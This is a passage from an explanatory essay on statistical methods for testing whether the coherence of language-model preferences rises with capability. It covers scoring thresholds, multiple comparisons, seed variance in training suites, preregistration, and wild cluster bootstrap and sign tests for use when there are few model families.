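| Chance of no drop at one step | Chance that the whole series passes |
|---|---|
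| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 94% |

The strict monotonicity rate can therefore more than triple while performance at each step improves by only 19 percentage points. GPT-5.4 Nano, Mini and Standard without reasoning have strict monotonicity rates of 25, 54 and 41 per cent. Under the same formula, they would avoid a drop about 80, 90 and 86 per cent of the time at each step. These differences are much smaller, but the order is the same. An all-or-nothing rule like this can exaggerate a trend or make it look like a jump, but it doesn't explain why Mini scores higher than Standard.

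Researchers had a similar argument about emergent abilities, skills that seemed to be absent in small models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring caused many of these jumps. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two scoring methods. One gave no credit unless the whole answer was exactly right. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic answers with some correct digits, scores improved much more smoothly with model size.

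Other researchers accepted part of this argument. Jason Wei, who had helped to popularise the idea of emergent abilities, replied that for some tasks only the exact answer is useful, so a jump in exact answers is a real change for the user. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that performance on some tasks is no better than guessing until a model's training loss (its average error in predicting text) falls below a certain value, even when the scoring gives partial credit. Thresholds in the scoring therefore explain some sudden improvements, but probably not all.

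The lesson applies to coherence too, because Mazeika and colleagues describe the value systems of large models as emergent. They mostly report gradual trends, which can be important without a sudden jump. Anyone who claims that coherence appears suddenly at a certain size should also show the jump on a score without a cut-off.

### How many analyses one data set allows

Each of these choices multiplies the number of possible results. Wang and colleagues' study alone has seven capability measures, two sets of tasks, two coherence-related scores, two kinds of correlation, and two samples, with and without the models that have strong position habits. That makes 7 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 112 possible correlations. Replacing logged cycle rates with raw ones or leaving out a vendor would add more.

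If capability and coherence were unrelated and a researcher ran 20 independent analyses, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Real analyses of one data set overlap, so the chance is lower, and the more closely the analyses agree, the lower it is. Switching from the Intelligence Index to GPQA Diamond barely changes the order of Wang and colleagues' models, so it adds little chance of a lucky result. Switching between strict monotonicity and the share of significant trends changes the order of Ajayi and colleagues' configurations almost completely. The choice of coherence score therefore leaves much more room for a misleading result than the choice of capability measure does.

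The Bonferroni correction, a simple safeguard, divides the significance threshold by the number of analyses. Wang and colleagues' correlation of −0.67 has a p-value of about 0.0012 if the 20 models are independent, so it would stay significant after correcting for about 40 analyses but not for all 112. The correction is too severe here because it doesn't account for the overlap between analyses. Wang and colleagues also took their measure of cycles from Mazeika and colleagues, which left them less room to search for a favourable score.

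In their prediction experiment, Ajayi and colleagues ran one test for each of 100 ladders. They corrected for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results to 5 per cent. This accounts for the number of ladders, but it can't account for the choice between strict monotonicity and the other scores, because that choice comes before any of these tests.

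The choice of subgroup can also affect the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues compare models by size in three families on two exams, with each exam's questions divided into five groups by difficulty. That gives 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 slopes, and some would rise by chance even if size had no effect. They had a reason beyond finding rising slopes to emphasize the hardest questions, because they care about advanced systems, which will face hard tasks. The evidence would be stronger if they had named that group as the decisive one before seeing the results, or if all three families had agreed.

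This problem can arise even when the researcher runs only one test. They might look at the data, see that one score gives a tidy line, and then find good reasons to prefer that score. The p-value is still too small, because with different data they would have chosen a different score.

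## How can a trend claim be tested properly?

A researcher who fixes the main score before collecting data can't pick it because of the results it gives. The rest of the design depends on the claim being tested. Careful tests of the models in a sample are enough to describe that sample, but a broader claim requires a sample that includes particular kinds of models.

| Claim | Suitable design | Main weakness |
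|---|---|---|
| Size raises coherence | Several sizes trained on the same data, with repeated runs | The models are much weaker than leading ones |
| Reasoning or later training raises coherence | One model in different settings or at different stages | The result may hold only for that model |
| The trend will continue | A fixed line, scored on models released later | It takes time and doesn't identify a cause |

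### Training one recipe at several sizes

*Pythia* (2023) introduced a set of models for studying the effects of size, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They all learned from the same text, and the developers released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. But the original set has only one training run per size, so researchers can't tell an effect of size from the luck of the random seed, a number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training text.

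*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, making ten per size. Accuracy was mostly stable from seed to seed, but two runs of the same size agreed on individual answers at only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Runs with nearly the same accuracy could therefore also differ in coherence.

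Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters became unstable and ended with unusually low accuracy. Someone with one run per size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting one of these at the largest size, where it would strongly affect the slope of the trend line.

Repeated runs show how large such differences usually are. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models, using 25 training texts, 14 sizes up to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. At the largest size, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy for some texts. If a coherence score varied this much, the standard error of the difference between two sizes would be

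2 × √(2 / seeds per size)

The standard error of the difference is 1.6 points with three seeds and 0.9 points with ten. A 3-point difference would therefore be less than two standard errors with three seeds, but more than three standard errors with ten seeds. The 25 texts also let a researcher check whether the effect of model size varies between texts.

Researchers can estimate this noise with less compute by comparing checkpoints from a single run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different data orders and ten with different starting values. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these models also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.86 for data order and 0.82 for starting values). On one science exam, accuracy varied by up to 1.7 points across a run's last 30 checkpoints. A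 researcher could estimate the noise in a coherence score the same way, but would first need to confirm that the relationship holds for that score. Checkpoints from one run still come from one model, so they don't count as independent points in a trend.

Researchers also need to separate the effects of model size and the amount of training text, because developers usually increase both. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) describes 255 models trained on three bodies of text at several fixed compute budgets. Within one budget, a larger model has to train on less text, so comparisons within and between budgets can separate the two effects. The team also gave the models AI-risk tests from Anthropic, so researchers can use suites of models like this one to study more than exam performance.

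The main drawback of open training suites is that their models are far less capable than frontier models. The largest PolyPythias model is about a twentieth the size of Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in Wang and colleagues' sample. Van der Wal and colleagues found that even their largest models did no better than guessing on four of the eight exams they used. A model that doesn't understand two options can't have a meaningful preference between them, so its cycle rate may reveal little about coherence.

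Newer suites include larger training runs. The largest model in the Delphi suite has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ operations to train, according to the Marin Community's description of another model in the suite, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. Meta says it trained Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in Wang and colleagues' study, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 7 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND formula. So even the largest Delphi run used only about a seventh as much compute. The Delphi models are also base models, while nearly all the models in the main coherence studies are assistants.

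Larger models would still need repeated runs. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much similar models of the same size disagree about the next token. Across the public model families they fitted, disagreement fell in proportion to N⁻ᵞ, where N is model size and γ ranged from 0.118 to 0.200. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces disagreement by only 24 to 37 per cent.

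### Changing one thing about one model

The best way to measure the effect of reasoning is to test the same model with reasoning on and off, as Ajayi and colleagues did with six models. This keeps the weights, training data and vendor the same. The researcher should also use the same questions and scoring method, and treat each model's two scores as a pair.

Later training is harder to study because vendors rarely release a model from every stage, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) covers models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and separates the base model from the stages that turn it into an assistant. Those stages include training on good answers to imitate, on pairs of better and worse answers, and with rewards for answers that a program can check. *Olmo 3* (2025) adds a Think version that reasons at length, an Instruct version that answers more directly,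 and RL-Zero, which goes straight from the base model to reward-based training.

Giving a model the same coherence test at every stage of training would show where its coherence changes. The test has to suit a base model as well as an assistant. Otherwise the scores could have the same problem as GLM-4.5 Base's low score, which may partly reflect the different way Ajayi and colleagues read its answers.

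A single run of a training stage can also mislead. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed. On a test of 1,000 questions, the usual margin for sampling error was 3.4 points either way, but the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. The researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their method to detect.

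Comparing two runs that share a seed, one with an extra training step and one without, can cancel part of this noise. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three different seeds. An extra training step raised the scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The scores varied by 0.5 points across seeds, but the gain varied by only 0.2, so three pairs were enough to show a consistent benefit for that model.

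Same-model comparisons measure the effect of one change well, but they don't show how far that effect generalises. Reasoning could help one OLMo model without helping another vendor's models.

### Predicting later models

To test a forecast, a researcher publishes the fitted line before the new models come out. The researcher also has to specify in advance the coherence test, the version of the capability index and which models will count, such as every model that ten named vendors release in the next six months. If the choice of models were left open, the researcher could test many and report only the ones near the line.

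The Delphi team used small models to forecast the final training loss of their largest run, and registered the forecast in advance. It was accurate to within 0.2 per cent, and the small runs used 300 times less compute than the large one.

*Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for Delphi's seven largest runs. The Delphi team's registered forecast had an average error of 0.018 nats (a unit of loss), compared with 0.149 for a standard scaling formula. A newer method reduced the error to 0.009, but its developers used runs that had already finished. The Delphi team's forecast is therefore stronger evidence of foresight, even though its error was larger.

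Coherence is probably harder to forecast than loss, because loss usually changes smoothly and all the Delphi models share a recipe. The Marin Community notes that smaller Delphi models score near chance on exams even as the probabilities they assign to the right answers improve. For small models, forecasting preference probabilities may therefore work better than forecasting cycle counts.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used models from many developers to estimate how well the best models perform at each level of training compute, then tested those estimates on later models. The estimates mostly stayed accurate, except in mathematics. A coherence trend could similarly hold for one kind of choice and fail for another.

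A useful forecast has to beat a simple alternative, such as predicting the old average for every new model. With a correlation of −0.67, the typical error around Wang and colleagues' line is √(1 − 0.67²), or about 0.74 times the error from predicting the average. One or two new models aren't enough to reliably show an advantage this size. Predicting that each new model will be as coherent as the vendor's previous one is a harder alternative to beat.

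Researchers who don't want to wait can fit the line to models released before a certain date and test it on the later ones. The test is weaker evidence if they have already seen the later results, because those results may have influenced how they built the forecast.

### Writing the plan first

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting or analysing the data. For a coherence trend, the plan should state which of the three claims is being tested, name one main score and one capability axis, and give the rules for excluding models. It should also say what counts as a family, since that choice can change the p-value.

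The researcher then fits the trend with family effects, as described earlier, to separate the slope within families from the slope between them. To generalise the slope to other families, the researcher has to treat each family as one unit in the test.

Suppose three families each have three sizes, and cycle probability falls with every increase in size. If size had no effect and all the models varied independently, each family would have a one-in-six chance of showing this pattern. The chance that all three families would fall at every step, or that all three would rise, is 2/216, or about 0.009. This is good evidence of a trend in those three families. But it is weak evidence about families in general, because there are only three of them. If each family's trend were equally likely to go up or down, all three would agree a quarter of the time.

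Resampling should keep families together for the same reason. In a family-level bootstrap, the researcher repeatedly draws whole families at random, with replacement, and refits the trend to each resample to see how much it varies. With five families, any given family is missing from about a third of the resamples, so the results can vary widely, which is a sign that five families are too few to estimate the trend reliably.

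### Inference with few families

Economists often group people by state or firm and use clustered standard errors to allow for similarities within each group. The method adds up the errors within each group, then estimates the uncertainty from how much these totals vary. This works well when there are many groups, but with only a few, the estimated variation is unreliable and often too small, and the usual test still treats it as accurate.

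Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, found that standard tests give too many false positives when there are only about 5 to 30 groups. In their simulations, tests designed to have a false positive rate of 5 per cent could have a rate of 10 per cent. Their bootstrap methods reduced it to 5 per cent.

One of these methods is the wild cluster bootstrap. For a coherence trend, it works as follows:

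1. Fit the data without a trend and record each model's residual.
2. Toss a coin for each family. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of every residual in that family.
3. Add these residuals back to the fitted values, refit the trend, and divide its slope by its clustered standard error.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the ratio is at least as far from zero as in the real data.

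Because one coin decides the sign for a whole family, its models keep whatever residuals they share.

For example, suppose the probability of a cycle changes by −3, −2, −2, −1, −1 and +1 percentage points in six model families for every ten-point increase in capability. The average slope is −1.33, and its basic clustered standard error is 0.51. The average is therefore 2.6 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.009 under the usual normal approximation.

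The wild cluster bootstrap compares this average with the averages produced by all 64 possible combinations of signs for the six slopes. The real slopes add up to −8, and eight combinations give a total at least that far from zero. The p-value is therefore 8/64, or 0.125. By this method the slopes look like weak evidence, though they looked like strong evidence by the other method.

The sign test is even simpler, because it uses only the direction of each family's slope. If capability has no effect within families, each slope is equally likely to rise or fall. The two-sided probability that all of them agree is

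p = 2 × (1/2)ᴳ

where G is the number of families. This is also the smallest p-value that the wild cluster bootstrap can give when it uses coin tosses, because there are only 2ᴳ combinations of signs.

| Families, all with the same direction | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |

If all the families agree, at least six are needed to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. If one disagrees, at least nine are needed, since eight out of nine gives p = 0.039 and seven out of eight gives p = 0.070.

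Only five of the ten vendors in Wang and colleagues' sample supplied more than one model. Even if cycles became rarer with capability within all five, the sign test would give a p-value of 0.0625. Mazeika and colleagues' list also has five vendors with more than one model. Counting Alibaba's two Qwen generations as separate families would make six and reduce the lowest possible p-value to 0.031, although generations from one vendor may not be independent. The plan therefore has to define a family before anyone calculates the slopes.

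*Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the coin-toss version of the wild cluster bootstrap can also fail when a few very large groups dominate the data, however many groups there are. This is relevant to Mazeika and colleagues' trend because Alibaba supplied 14 of the 33 models on their list. Giving each family's slope equal weight, as in the example above, prevents the vendor with the most models from dominating, but gives more influence to families whose slopes are poorly measured.

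### What such checks have changed

*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), an economics study, reports ordinary clustered and wild-cluster p-values for six results from 484 observations. Four of the ordinary p-values were below 0.05. With the wild cluster bootstrap, two of these rose above it, from 0.042 to 0.057 and from 0.039 to 0.054. The estimated effects and the researchers' overall interpretation stayed the same, but the evidence for those two results was weaker than it had seemed.

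Similarly, the apparent effect of size in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* was no longer significant once the analysis grouped measurements by model.

Other patterns have been replicated. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) tests whether models go through similar phases of behaviour as they learn, and finds that they do. The researchers used ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, as well as GPT-2 models trained on different text with several seeds. They left out one seed at both GPT-2 sizes because the larger model trained with it had a known fault. Agreement across separately trained suites is better evidence of a general pattern than many checkpoints from one suite.

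### Reporting every defensible analysis

Even with a good plan, researchers can reasonably disagree about some choices. Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel proposed multiverse analysis in 2016 to handle this. The researcher lists the defensible options at each step, runs every combination, and reports all the results.

Wang and colleagues' published checks amount to a small multiverse analysis. Across their seven capability measures and the filter for position habits, the correlation between capability and log cycle probability ranges from −0.82 to −0.60 on the Quora questions and from −0.63 to −0.25 on the GDPval tasks. The correlation is always negative, but its strength on the GDPval tasks depends much more on the choice of analysis.

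A full version would add raw cycle rates, separate slopes within and between families, and refits that drop one vendor at a time. It should leave out analyses that can't test the claim, such as one that treats Ajayi and colleagues' 16 configurations as independent models or uses within-ladder accuracy as the coherence score.

The range of results is not a confidence interval, because all the analyses use the same models and could agree closely while all being wrong about models in general. To test the whole set at once, a researcher can convert all the scores to a common scale, apply the coin tosses from the wild cluster bootstrap, rerun every analysis on the altered data, and record the median slope. Repeating this shows how often chance alone would produce a median at least as far from zero as the real one. This test accounts for the overlap between analyses, but it still needs enough model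 families.

### The objection that there are too few vendors

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and few of them sell several sizes of the same generation. With three or four suitable families, no family-level sign test can reach a p-value of 0.05. Requiring that threshold for publishing a trend in frontier models would be unreasonable.

A narrower trend claim is easier to test. A study that tests nearly every leading model on the market can describe the trend in that market with little need to generalise from a sample, so the main uncertainty is how well it measured each model. But the small number of vendors becomes a serious limit when the claim extends to future models or to the effect of size itself.

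Researchers can also compare more families by including open models. Qwen, Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Pythia and Delphi come from six organisations, and each family includes several sizes. If all six slopes had the same sign, the p-value would be 0.031. But the families aren't fully independent. Delphi uses Qwen 3's architecture and Llama 3's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and any of these models may have been trained on some of the same web pages. The comparison should also use base models throughout, since Delphi has no assistant versions.

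Much of the remaining work takes little money. Anyone can write a plan, or use Wang and colleagues' published responses to fit family effects or run a multiverse analysis. Training many large models from scratch is expensive, but researchers can use the suites that others have already released.
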